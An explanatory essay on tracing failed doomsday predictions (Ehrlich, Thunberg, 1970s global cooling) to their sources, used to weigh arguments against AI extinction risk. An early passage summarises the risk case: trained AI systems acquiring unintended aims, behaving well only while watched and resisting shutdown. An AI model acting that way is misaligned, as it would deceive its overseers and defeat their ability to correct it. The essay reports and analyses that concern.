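# Checking the historical record before citing past failed doom predictions against AI risk

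## The argument from failed predictions, and what has to be checked

Some researchers and company heads warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or mass death, a possibility usually called AI risk. Doubters reply that people have predicted the end of the world, or at least of civilisation, for centuries, and that it hasn't happened. Scientists and writers foretold mass famine, dry oil wells and dying oceans, but the predicted dates passed and the world carried on. Newspapers, magazines and think tanks publish collections of such predictions. A failed-prediction list is a collection whose compiler presents every item as wrong.

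In steps, the argument goes:

1. In past decades experts predicted many catastrophes.
2. None of those catastrophes happened.
3. The warning about AI is another prediction of that kind.
4. So the warning about AI is probably wrong too.

The argument is inductive, so past failed predictions can at most make the next disaster less likely. How much less likely depends on how many cases there are, who picked them and how closely AI resembles them.

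The warning is roughly that AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better AI. The argument is that developers train these systems on data and feedback instead of writing their goals in line by line, so a system can end up with aims that nobody intended, and can behave well while its makers are watching. If it could also improve itself, carry out long plans and resist being switched off, people might lose control of it for good and die as a result. The mildest version is the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others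 give numbers. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Pinker (2026), himself a sceptic, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander has named figures between one in five and one in three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that Bengio chairs, found more evidence than a year earlier, but still too little to determine reliably whether present abilities will lead to a loss of control.

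### The argument in use

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the argument bluntly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a CSIS essay from around 2023. He calls AI the latest of "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, claims from the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people, and a pundit who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. He briefly dismisses the AI warnings, writing that "the question is not whether they are right, since they are not".

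Two of Lewis's own cases fit that verdict poorly. Covid broke out within months of the pundit's warning and killed seven million people by Lewis's count, so the pundit overestimated a disaster that did happen. Lewis also exempts nuclear war from the list. He regards it as a real existential danger, which governments reduced by dismantling warheads. By his account, at least one of the famous warnings was sound, and people acted on it.

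*Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 31 March 2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, to Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation. McKenzie opens with an apocalyptic sentence that could pass for Yudkowsky's, reveals that Ehrlich wrote it, and concludes that history will prove Yudkowsky "just as wrong". He also makes an objection that doesn't depend on Ehrlich's record. Yudkowsky often compares fighting a superhuman AI to a child playing chess against an engine. McKenzie answers that chess, unlike the world, is a bounded game that a machine can play against itself millions of times.

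The argument became prominent again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Two days after that report, Issues & Insights published the editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), which opens with quotations from Coxon in 2026, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg in 2018 and Ehrlich in 1970. The quotation attributed to Coxon is "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." A few sentences later, the editorial quotes his actual post, which says that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by then. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues thought possible, but the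 opening quotation presents it as his own flat assertion.

Other writers draw a more modest conclusion from similar lists. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists failed predictions by Ehrlich, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a head of the Smithsonian Institution and a petroleum geologist, and concludes that readers should take AI fears with "a grain of salt". The columnist Cal Thomas (2026), in *Will AI cause Doomsday?*, lists mostly religious doomsday predictions, including one based on a hen in Leeds whose owner had written "Christ is coming" on its eggs, but still recommends caution about AI.

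So the list can be used to support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that people should be careful with confident prophets, especially those who name a date. A handful of well-documented mistaken warnings is enough to support this, and Ehrlich's famine predictions supply some. McKenzie adds that believing Ehrlich also harmed people, through forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. The weak claim is compatible with thinking that AI has a 5% or 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The strong claim is that AI risk is negligible and governments can ignore it. Lewis and McKenzie argue along these lines, but this claim needs much more support.

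The two uses are easy to confuse. Bailey advises taking such predictions with a grain of salt, then endorses the view that now is not the time to regulate AI. Scepticism about predictions does not by itself justify that view, though he also argues that people learn to handle new technologies by trial and error. Sceptics can also object without citing history. In the week of Coxon's resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) sorts Coxon's statements into the true, the speculative and those outside Coxon's expertise. An objection of this kind has to be answered on its merits, whether or not the list of failed predictions holds up.

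### Terms

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate how likely an event is in the new case. For a new restaurant, the class might be every restaurant that opened in the same city in the past ten years. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class in which the event happened, so if 300 of 1,000 such restaurants closed within a year, the base rate of closing is 30%. Another forecaster might count only restaurants with experienced owners and get a different figure from equally good data. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which reference class to use.

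An *expert consensus* is a view held at the time by a large majority of the researchers working on a question, not just by one prominent scientist. In 2008, for example, physicists agreed that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth.

A *conditional prediction* states what will happen if something else does or does not happen. The Thunberg line in the Issues & Insights column, for example, is a prediction that humanity will end *unless* people stop using fossil fuels within five years. As printed, the line sets a five-year deadline for stopping but gives no date for the extinction, so humanity's survival so far does not show it to be false, though it may be doubtful on other grounds.

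The remaining two terms describe warnings whose harm did not occur as predicted. A *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. Thomas also recounts an example from 1910, when people feared that Halley's Comet would hit the Earth or poison it, and the comet passed harmlessly without any intervention. An *averted prediction* is a warning that led people to prevent or reduce the harm. The standard example is the hole in the ozone layer, which Petillo, in *Memetic Judo #1*, classes as a true warning of a harm that international cooperation averted.

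### The five premises

The strong use of this argument depends on five claims: that the predictions were made, that experts broadly held them, that they failed because they were mistaken, that the list is a fair sample of warnings, and that AI risk belongs with them. Readers can check each claim through patient library research. It makes sense to check them in that order, because each presupposes the ones before it. For example, asking how many scientists agreed with a prediction is useful only if someone made it.

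To confirm that the predictions were made, the checker has to find the original text and copy out the whole sentence, with its date and any "if", "could" or "unless". Compilers often work from other compilers (Thomas took his doomsdays from an Encyclopaedia Britannica list), and Issues & Insights made Coxon's words stronger within a single editorial, so a quotation from 1970 could easily have changed. A coding sheet with the same questions for every prediction helps the checker avoid going easy on the ones that suit them.

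*Experts broadly held them.* Some people who compile failed predictions claim this outright. The Washington Examiner's *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* attributes the failures to "leading scientific experts" along with journalists and politicians. But the predictions in these lists often come from people without the relevant expertise. Lewis's essay cites a magazine, unnamed "others" and a pundit, and includes the zombie apocalypse among the catastrophes that never came. Bailey cites stronger authorities, but one is a philosopher giving odds on nuclear war and another is Colin Campbell, a petroleum geologist who went beyond his expertise in oil production to warn of the possible extinction of *Homo sapiens*. A famous person's forecast is evidence of what that person believed. Finding out what a field believed requires reading what it published at the time,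 including the papers that never made headlines. Global cooling in the 1970s is the classic test, and the famine forecasts are a harder one because that alarm had more scientific support.

*They failed because they were mistaken.* Checking this premise requires asking what would have happened if nobody had listened to the warnings. The answer is obvious for the comet, but takes more work to establish for acid rain, the ozone layer and the year 2000 computer bug, because governments and companies spent heavily on addressing all three. Listing them as "panics" treats successful prevention as evidence against warning people.

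A further difficulty is that an outcome can count against a probabilistic forecast without refuting it. Russell told an interviewer in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, which gave survival a probability of about one in four. Someone certain of survival gave it a probability of 1, so humanity's survival was about four times as likely on that view as on Russell's. For a forecast like Hubinger's, which puts the risk at 10%, the ratio is 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1, so ten years without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish his forecast from one that puts the risk at zero.

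The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, predicts that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists will announce that they were 90 percent right. He has a point about any single forecast, since one 10% warning that comes to nothing is only weak evidence that the number was too high. Scoring many forecasts together gives a stronger test. If fifty independent warnings were each correctly set at 10%, the chance that all of them would come to nothing is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If that happened, it would be fair to say that the forecasters had set their numbers too high.

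*The list is a fair sample.* List-makers argue for this claim least. In its summary line, the Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) claims that dire predictions have accompanied "every so-called dangerous advance", but a few anecdotes cannot support a claim about every case. A list of failed predictions also leaves out the warnings that came true. Scott Alexander, who has an obvious stake in the debate, makes this case on his blog Astral Codex Ten by citing dangers that people worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. He also explains why the selection matters. Suppose someone argues that Russia will beat Ukraine because it has good tanks. This would be mild evidence if it came from a neutral observer who had picked one aspect of the war at random, but it is worth almost nothing from someone searching for points in Russia's favour, since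 we could have guessed beforehand that Russia would be ahead in something.

A failed prediction likewise adds little evidence, because everybody already knew that some warnings come to nothing. A collection assembled without looking at the outcomes would help, with the fears of trains and coffee recorded accurately. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for something close to this. The post also notes that nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so no collection could include one.

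*AI risk belongs with them.* The similarity between AI risk and the earlier cases is the hardest thing to settle, and it can't be judged until those cases have been examined. Even Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which treats AI as the latest in a long series of techno-apocalypses, grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and that readers should evaluate it separately. The forum post usefully suggests recording whether the people giving each warning were also building the technology, and whether the warning could have stood up to scrutiny at the time. On the first point, AI looks unusual, because the signatories of the 2023 statement include the heads of two leading laboratories. Lewis would be unimpressed, because he thinks companies and commentators have learned that frightening stories win them attention and a bigger audience. That may explain some executives'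 warnings, but it is a rather poor explanation for a warning from a researcher who resigns.

It makes sense to turn the record into a probability for AI only after answering all five questions. The next step is to hold the AI warnings to the same standard, starting with what AI experts as a group believe. Some dated forecasts about AI have already come due and can go on the coding sheet with Ehrlich's. For the rest, McKenzie asked Yudkowsky a good question: by what date, if nothing has happened, will you admit that you were wrong? People who forecast that AI would never amount to much should answer it too.

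## Tracing a listed prediction to its source

The best-known lists of failed environmental predictions go back to two collections. The older is *Earth Day, Then and Now* (2000), written for the magazine Reason by Ronald Bailey, a science writer who later cited failed predictions against the AI warnings. It quotes what scientists, activists and magazines forecast in the spring of 1970, when the first Earth Day, an American environmental demonstration, took place. Bailey names the speaker and usually the publication, so a reader can look up Ehrlich's forecast, that 100 to 200 million people would starve each year, in the April 1970 issue of Mademoiselle.

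The economist Mark Perry made a list out of Bailey's article. Perry's *Earth Day Reading* (2007) gave a few excerpts, and Perry (2015) based an anniversary post on the article. In Reason's *Happy Earth Day* (2016), Bailey thanked Perry, who had "mined my article" for 18 wrong predictions. The Foundation for Economic Education reposted them in *18 Spectacularly Wrong Predictions* (2018), and the conservative group Eagle Forum reprinted them in *Apocalypse Not Yet* (2025). All five pieces draw on the same magazine article, so they are not independent sources.

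The newer collection is *Wrong Again*, which Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. They thank Tony Heller, a blogger who had collected many of the newspaper clippings. The list came out on 18 September 2019, two days before a global climate strike, and the Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019) announced it the same day. The Washington Times (2019) reprinted entries as bare headlines, and the columnist Walter Williams based a piece for The Daily Signal on the list. The two collections come from related circles, since Bailey (2004) listed the institute among his affiliations in testimony to Congress, but this doesn't affect whether the quotations are accurate.

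Predictions change as they are copied. In 2009 Gordon Brown, then British prime minister, warned that the world had 50 days to act, which became "less than 90 days" in National Review. A later list of fifty entries, *Fifty Years of Trusting the Science*, moves the date for a Siberian climate in Britain from 2020 to 2024 and includes at least three newspaper stories twice. Hundreds of Facebook posts carried a version that named no speakers. The wording examined in Science Feedback's *Scientists didn’t announce impending environmental catastrophes every decade since the 1970s* attributes four predictions of disaster, each due in ten years, to "Government funded science". A list can also gain standing without becoming more accurate. In *The big list of failed climate predictions*, Watts (2014) published a list that a reader had left in the comments on his blog, and eight years later it was in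 the record of a US House hearing.

### The procedure and the coding sheet

The checker first finds the earliest publication, because later ones may have altered the claim. This can take a few steps. The Competitive Enterprise Institute credits its 1967 famine entry to the Salt Lake Tribune, while The Washington Times credits the Los Angeles Times, presumably because one paper carried the other's story. For "New ice age by 2070" the institute cites a 2015 publication by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, but the blog Fabius Maximus (2009) traced the claim to a letter that the geologists George Kukla and R. K. Matthews sent to President Nixon on 3 December 1972.

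The checker next reads the passage around the quotation, including the article under any headline, because newspaper editors usually write headlines and scientists rarely see them beforehand. The checker fills in the coding sheet only after this reading. The table applies the sheet to the institute's entry "Ice age by 2000", which cites the Boston Globe. AgWeb's *Doomsday Addiction* reproduces the opening of the Globe's article.

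| Field | What to record | James Lodge in the Boston Globe, 16 April 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker and field | Who made the claim, and what they worked on | Lodge, an atmospheric chemist |
| Exact claim | The whole sentence, with its verb | Air pollution *may* blot out the sun and cause a new ice age |
| Severity | Local, regional, global, or global catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
| Date | When the harm is due | The first third of the 21st century, so up to about 2033 |
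| Stated probability | A number, or the hedging word | No number, only "may" |
| Condition | Any "if" or "unless" | If population growth and resource use continue at the 1970 rate |
| Single voice or official body | Whose view it was | Single voice |
| Outcome | Happened, did not happen, not yet due, or cannot be scored | Not yet due |

The Globe's headline summarized Lodge's warning as a new ice age "by 21st Century", and Ebell and Milloy changed that to "by 2000". The warning was almost certainly mistaken, and a checker may say so, but it had not expired in 2019 because its deadline is 2033.

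The claim field should keep the source's verb, because a compiler can turn a warning into a prediction. In 1970 a New York Times editorial urged people to stop pollution to save the race from "possible extinction". The Washington Policy Center's *Earth Day 2008 predictions of environmental disaster were wrong* (2008) says the newspaper "foresaw" extinction. The checker should fill in the outcome field last, so that knowing the outcome doesn't influence the other answers, and should use independent data. Compilers also make mistakes about outcomes. Bailey writes that a world population of 6 billion in 2000, when forecasters had expected 7 billion, was nearly 30 percent below the forecast; the shortfall is about 14 percent. Ebell and Milloy dismiss a drought forecast by writing that the last really dry year in the American Midwest was 1988, which omits the severe drought of 2012.

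If the source can't be found, the checker can try archived pages and reposts, or ask the speaker if they are still alive, though people tend to remember their old forecasts as better than they were. If the search still fails, the checker should record the earliest version available, with its date, and mark the entry "untraced". The compiler's paraphrase shouldn't be used in place of the source, and a failed search doesn't show that nobody made the prediction. HotWhopper, a blog that audited a list Watts had published, wrote after one such search: "That doesn't mean it doesn't exist." If many entries remain untraced, the checker can do the count with and without them to see whether the conclusion depends on predictions whose sources haven't been found.

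### The Competitive Enterprise Institute's entries

The Washington Examiner reported 30 predictions, but the published list has 29 dated headings. Ebell and Milloy did not sort their entries, so the classification below is this report's own. Another coder might classify two or three entries differently, for instance because some newspaper articles describe a research team's work.

| Who stands behind the claim | Entries |
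|---|---|
| One scientist, or a few writing together | 13 |
| A politician, prince or public official | 7 |
| A news headline, newspaper column or book review | 7 |
| A commissioned study, or a comparison of climate models | 2 |
| An official scientific assessment | 0 |

Ehrlich and the NASA climate scientist James Hansen account for seven of the thirteen entries in the top row. Al Gore accounts for two of the politicians' entries. The closest thing to an official document is a study that two consultants wrote for the Pentagon, which is the source for "Britain to have Siberian climate by 2020". No entry cites a report by a national academy or by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. Ebell and Milloy claim only that the people who made such predictions often held respected positions in government and science, and the table supports that.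 It doesn't support the stronger claim that experts in general believed these predictions.

The count for severity does more to weaken any comparison with AI risk. If every heading is read at its most alarming, 12 of the 29 predict global catastrophe. The others include hotter summers in Washington, a flooded highway in New York, British children who have never seen snow, and five versions of the claim that the Arctic would soon lose its summer sea ice. The dates for those five have passed, and the Arctic still has summer ice. They belong in a record of failed predictions, but as one mistake that several people made about a regional change.

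Three of the 12 are deadlines for action: Brown's 50 days, Prince Charles's eight years and a French foreign minister's 500 days. Each man was saying when it would be too late to prevent a disaster, without dating the disaster. That leaves nine. Three of those give no date for the harm, among them TIME's *Another Ice Age?* (1974), whose headline is a question. Three more were not yet due when the list appeared in 2019: Lodge's ice age, Kukla and Matthews's, and one that the Washington Examiner itself dated to 2021, attributing it to a NASA expert. (2021 has since passed without an ice age. The scientist had also said, according to The Daily Signal's *9 Past Climate Change Forecasts*, that the cooling would have to be sustained for five to ten years.)

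Three entries were predictions of global catastrophe whose deadlines had passed when Ebell and Milloy published. Two are from Ehrlich, who predicted famine by 1975 and said that everybody would disappear "in a cloud of blue steam" within 20 years "unless we're extremely lucky". The third is from a 2002 newspaper column by George Monbiot, who warned of famine within about ten years unless rich people gave up meat, fish and dairy. They didn't, and the famine did not come, so his prediction was wrong.

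Three failed predictions by two people are a weak basis for judging experts. Bailey's article would support the argument better, because its famine forecasts are more numerous, more specific and often close to what the speakers wrote.

### Two quotations followed to the end

Two other quotations, neither on the institute's list, show how much a quotation can come to differ from its source. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, and Senator James Inhofe both cited the National Science Board, which governs the main American agency for funding basic research, as evidence that scientists had recently feared an ice age. Inhofe's text, on the website of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, quotes the board as observing in 1972 that the present warm period should be "drawing to an end...leading into the next glacial age." Readers would naturally take this to mean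 that the change would come soon.

The sentence comes from the National Science Board's *Patterns and Perspectives in Environmental Science* (1972), where it ends with "some 20,000 years from now". The ellipsis replaces a clause about a long colder period, but nothing marks the cut at the end. The board then added that people had possibly, or even probably, already altered the environment so much that the climate of the near future would take a different course. It said that cleared forests and industrial dust would cool the Earth by making it reflect more sunlight, while carbon dioxide from industry would warm it.

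This entry quotes an official body, which most lists don't. On the coding sheet, however, the date is about 20,000 years away, the board itself doubted that the natural pattern would hold, and the outcome is "not yet due". Inhofe pairs it with a 1974 statement by the same board that world temperature had fallen over the previous 20 to 30 years. That statement describes measurements, so it doesn't belong on a list of predictions.

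The Thunberg line that Issues & Insights printed beside Coxon's went through more intermediaries. In January 2018 James Anderson, a Harvard atmospheric chemist who had helped show how industrial chemicals destroy the ozone layer, lectured at the University of Chicago. McMahon reported in Forbes, in *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change*, that Anderson called for an effort on the scale of wartime industry within five years and put the chance of any permanent Arctic ice surviving after 2022 at "essentially zero". None of his remarks in that report mention human extinction.

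On 19 February, a small news site called Grit Post rewrote the Forbes story and added the claim of extinction, under the headline "Humans Will Go Extinct if We Don't Fix Climate Change by 2023". The site has since disappeared, but a blog's reading list, *Feature reference articles 11* (2018), preserves the headline, the date and the opening lines. Thunberg, then 15, tweeted the article's first sentence on 21 June 2018, in quotation marks and with a link. Issues & Insights left out the sentence's opening words, "A top climate scientist is warning that", which made a quoted report of someone else's warning look like her own assertion.

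Thunberg's tweet set 2023 as the deadline for giving up fossil fuels. She deleted it in March 2023, and commentators took this as an admission. Snopes (2024) collects several of their posts, which wrongly treat 2023 as the year the world would end. On 21 June 2023, Donald Trump Jr. shared a post marking the day as her predicted "beginning of the end of the world", and more than 99,000 people liked it.

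Anderson told FactCheck.org, for *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023), that the Grit Post version was "a total distortion" and that he would never say such a thing. He said his actual claim was that no floating Arctic ice would remain by 2022 if it kept disappearing at the observed rate. Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn’t predict the world would end in June 2023* (2023) found no video or transcript of the lecture. Someone obtained the slides from the university and uploaded them as *Five Years To Act*, noting that the Forbes article is the only published account of what Anderson said. The evidence therefore consists of a journalist's quotations, the slides and Anderson's recollection five years later, all of which indicate that the dated claim was about ice.

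The checker's coding sheet now has two rows. The first is for a sentence about human extinction that no scientist is known to have said. It states a condition but gives no date for the extinction. Thunberg spread the sentence, and it misreported Anderson's views. The second row is for Anderson's forecast about the ice, which ran through 2022 and failed, at least as Forbes quoted it. Floating ice remained, which Anderson attributed to the shelter of Greenland's ice. This overconfident extrapolation by one chemist belongs on a list of failed predictions, but it is a much smaller failure than a failed prediction of human extinction would be.

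### Recurring errors

Most of the distortions in these lists are of five kinds.

- *Headline for study.* The compiler copies the headline and leaves the article or the research unread. "Ice age by 2000" began this way.
- *Dropped condition.* In 1989 a UN official told the Associated Press that rising seas could obliterate whole nations if governments had not reversed global warming by 2000. In the institute's heading the nations themselves are due to go by 2000. *Fifty Years of Trusting the Science* restores the condition in one entry and omits it in the next.
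- *Dropped time scale.* Besides the 20,000 years, there is the flooded West Side Highway in New York, which the institute dates to 2019. The question is the subject of Skeptical Science's *Examining Hansen's prediction about the West Side Highway*, which draws on messages from Hansen and from Bob Reiss, the writer who had interviewed him. Reiss had asked Hansen to imagine the city in 40 years, with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, so the date was about 2028 and there was a condition as well.
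- *Scenario read as forecast.* A scenario is a worked-out possible future that its authors do not present as the expected one. Bailey himself uses the word for Ehrlich's "Eco-Catastrophe!", an essay in which 200,000 Americans die in smog disasters in 1973, but the essay still supplies material for the 18 "predictions". The Pentagon's consultants likewise put "scenario" in their title.
- *One voice for a field.* Peter Gunter wrote in 1970 that demographers agreed "almost unanimously" on a timetable of spreading famine. Behind the Black's *Earth Day predictions from 1970* comments that a consensus had been reached. Gunter was a professor of philosophy, and his sentence is evidence of what he thought demographers believed.

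The same errors could make a warning look better than it was. A supporter of Ehrlich who quoted only his "unless we're extremely lucky" would omit the alarming half of the sentence, and the coding sheet would reveal that too.

Deadlines for action need separate handling because the harm they warn of may come decades later. When a deadline passes, nobody can yet tell whether it is too late to act. But Net Zero Watch's *A Short History Of Climate Alarm* has a point when it mocks Prince Charles for announcing one deadline after another. A speaker who announces a new last chance after the first expires has in effect withdrawn the first. The checker can record that as the speaker's failure without drawing any conclusion about the harm.

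### Warnings without a date

Some warnings give no date. Issues & Insights includes "nuclear winter" among the dangers that were supposed to end us. The scientists who proposed it in the 1980s argued that after a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. No such war has happened, so the prediction has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

Lists of failed doom predictions also often include the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project researchers, has used the clock since 1947 to show how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe. Midnight stands for catastrophe, but the minutes do not stand for any length of time, so the 1953 setting of two minutes to midnight did not predict a catastrophe in that or any other year. The editors have moved the hand backwards as well as forwards, and in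 1991, as the Cold War ended, they set it at 17 minutes to midnight.

Survival is still evidence about such warnings if they imply a rate. If the chance of nuclear war were 5% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.95^80, or under 2%, so anyone who believed in a constant risk that high should lower their estimate. At 1% a year the chance is 0.99^80, about 45%, so 80 years without a nuclear war are hardly surprising. A warning that gives neither a date nor a rate can't be tested even in this way. It should be recorded as "cannot be scored" and left out of the counts of both failures and successes. This label doesn't count in the forecaster's favor, since someone who never commits to a date or a number gives the public no way to find out whether to trust their next warning.

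## Finding what experts thought: global cooling in the 1970s

At least four of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's 29 entries concern a coming ice age, and people who cite this episode often say that scientists in general expected one. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) claims that in the 1970s "all the climate scientists believed an ice age was coming". To test that claim, the checker counts the papers climate researchers published and how often colleagues cited them, looks for polls from the time, and reads the assessments scientists wrote for governments. Global cooling is a good case to learn from because all of this evidence survives and two camps have counted the literature and reached opposite results.

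### Cooling, haze and ice ages

By the early 1970s most climate researchers accepted that the world had been getting colder. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) traces this view to J. Murray Mitchell, an American government climatologist. In 1963 he published averages from nearly 200 weather stations, which showed temperature rising from the 1880s to about 1940 and then falling. Scientists of the time put the fall at roughly 0.3°C, but later data show a smaller one. May (2020), who thinks the cooling scare was real and widespread, cites a reconstruction with about 0.09°C of global cooling between 1944 and 1977. Most of the cooling happened in the Northern Hemisphere, and by 1976 two researchers had noticed that temperature readings in the Southern Hemisphere were rising.

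Researchers who tried to explain the cooling often blamed aerosols, the fine particles and droplets that chimneys, farm fires and volcanoes put into the air. Burning coal produces both aerosols, which mostly cool the Earth, and carbon dioxide, which warms it, so the question was which effect would be larger. Reid Bryson, a meteorologist at the University of Wisconsin, told journalists and Congress that he thought the cooling would be. *Aerosols* (2026), an online history from the American Institute of Physics, recounts the meteorologist William Kellogg's 1975 reply that rain washes particles out of the lower air within weeks. Carbon dioxide stays for centuries and accumulates, so he expected warming to dominate in the end.

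Geologists were meanwhile working out the timing of the ice ages, which follow slow, regular changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt. Warm periods like the present one had typically lasted about 10,000 years, so the next glaciation was in a sense due. In 1976 James Hays and colleagues forecast extensive northern ice, but over several thousand years and without counting the effect of burning fossil fuels. A journalist could easily mix up a measured cooling, a theory about industrial haze and an ice age that was "due".

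### What Rasool and Schneider calculated

In July 1971, Rasool and Schneider's *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols* estimated how large increases in both pollutants would affect the Earth's temperature. They worked at a NASA institute in New York. Stephen Schneider, who later became a prominent voice on global warming, had never published on climate before.

They modelled the atmosphere as one average column of 60 layers and calculated the surface temperature at which the Earth would lose as much heat as it absorbs from sunlight. Extra carbon dioxide holds heat back, so the surface has to warm until the two balance again. In their model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by only 0.8°C, and multiplying it by eight warmed it by less than 2°C. Extra aerosol hardly changed the outgoing heat but reflected more sunlight, and each equal increase cooled the surface more than the last.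 Four times as much aerosol lowered the surface temperature by up to 3.5°C. If that lasted several years, they wrote, it "could be sufficient to trigger an ice age!"

Rasool and Schneider's prediction was conditional on a large increase in pollution. They cited a projection that humanity's potential to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in 50 years, and calculated what would happen if this raised the background haze fourfold. They gave no probability for that rise, writing only that it "cannot be ruled out as a possibility within the next century", and they ended by saying that nuclear power may have largely replaced fossil fuels by then. Even a careful historian can loosen such a condition. The American Institute of Physics' account describes them as expecting 3.5°C of cooling if dust doubled again in 50 years, but they had assumed four times the 1971 level.

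Critics found flaws in the paper within a year, some of which Schneider and his co-author had already acknowledged. In 1975 Schneider and a colleague checked an improved model against the dust from volcanic eruptions and concluded that the earlier paper had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. In the new model, carbon dioxide became the dominant influence soon after 1980. Two other modellers, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, had calculated in 1967 that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 2°C of warming. In Discover's *Whatever Happened to Global Cooling?*, Schneider said that he had talked about global cooling and had also explained within three years what was wrong with the idea. The fourfold rise in aerosols didn't happen, partly because industrial countries passed clean-air laws.

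### Counting the papers

Peterson and colleagues tested whether climate scientists of the 1970s agreed that cooling, or a full ice age, was imminent. They searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal Nature and JSTOR, which holds many scholarly journals. They searched mainly for "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling", but also used some less direct terms. They then followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the field.

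They kept papers from 1965 to 1979 that projected climate change over decades to a century, or discussed something that drives it on that timescale. They excluded conference proceedings but included a few prestigious reports that may not have been peer reviewed. They also excluded papers on causes that nobody had clear reason to expect soon, such as more volcanic eruptions or large fleets of supersonic airliners. Papers that estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide counted as warming, and those that estimated the cooling from industrial aerosols counted as cooling. Papers counted as neutral if they projected no change, weighed both influences without choosing between them, or stated that not enough was known.

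Peterson and colleagues' survey included 7 cooling, 20 neutral and 44 warming papers. They also counted citations up to 1983 to see which papers other scientists paid attention to.

| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| Share of all papers | 10% | 28% | 62% |
| Share without the neutral papers | 14% | – | 86% |
| Citations | 325 | 424 | 2,043 |
| Share of all citations | 12% | 15% | 73% |
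| Share without the neutral papers | 14% | – | 86% |

These totals combine two different periods. Counted by year, the survey's list has 5 cooling, 10 neutral and 13 warming papers through 1974, then 2, 10 and 31 from 1975 to 1979. Warming papers were the largest group in the earlier period, but at 46% they weren't a majority. So in 1973, climate scientists as a group did not expect cooling, but they had not settled on warming either.

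A survey of this kind uses what scientists wrote at the time, so hindsight can't change the evidence. Peterson and colleagues concede that no search finds every paper, and that nobody can reproduce theirs exactly from the search terms because they followed references by hand. They also acknowledge that a citation may come from a critic, and Rasool and Schneider's much-criticised paper received 144 of the 325 cooling citations.

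Most importantly, Peterson and colleagues concede that most of the papers contain no clear temperature forecast for 2000. The survey often classifies a paper by which influence on climate its authors studied, assuming that both carbon dioxide and aerosols were increasing. A physicist's paper on how haze reflects sunlight therefore counts as "cooling", even if he privately expected the warming from carbon dioxide to be stronger. So the count partly reflects which problems people worked on. Peterson and colleagues also don't report having a second person classify the papers independently, a check that would be useful now that others dispute the labels.

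### Polls and official assessments

After the severe American winter of 1976–77, the National Defense University in Washington ran a poll asking climatologists directly what they expected. Peterson and colleagues cite it as finding that 24 eminent climatologists collectively leaned towards slight warming. Stewart and Glantz give a fuller account in their 1985 critique, *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting*. The poll's organisers wrote to 28 panelists and got 24 replies, but only 19 of those answered the question about global temperature in 2000. One panelist expected large cooling, three moderate cooling, ten little change, four moderate warming and one large warming.

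About half the panel was in the middle category and the rest split almost evenly between warming and cooling, so there was no consensus on either. At most, this shows that few of them expected anything drastic by 2000. The lean towards warming comes largely from the middle category, which ran from 0.05°C colder to 0.25°C warmer.

Stewart and Glantz doubt that the poll supports even that much. Most of the panelists had no training in climatology, and the organisers had picked them partly for the diversity of their views, so the share of panelists holding each view doesn't represent the field. The panelists had to draw their forecasts on a printed graph whose scale covered a single degree, which discouraged extreme answers. The organisers then averaged the forecasts into one curve, which gave a false impression of agreement. Anyone checking an old poll should look for the individual answers,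 but in this case they no longer exist.

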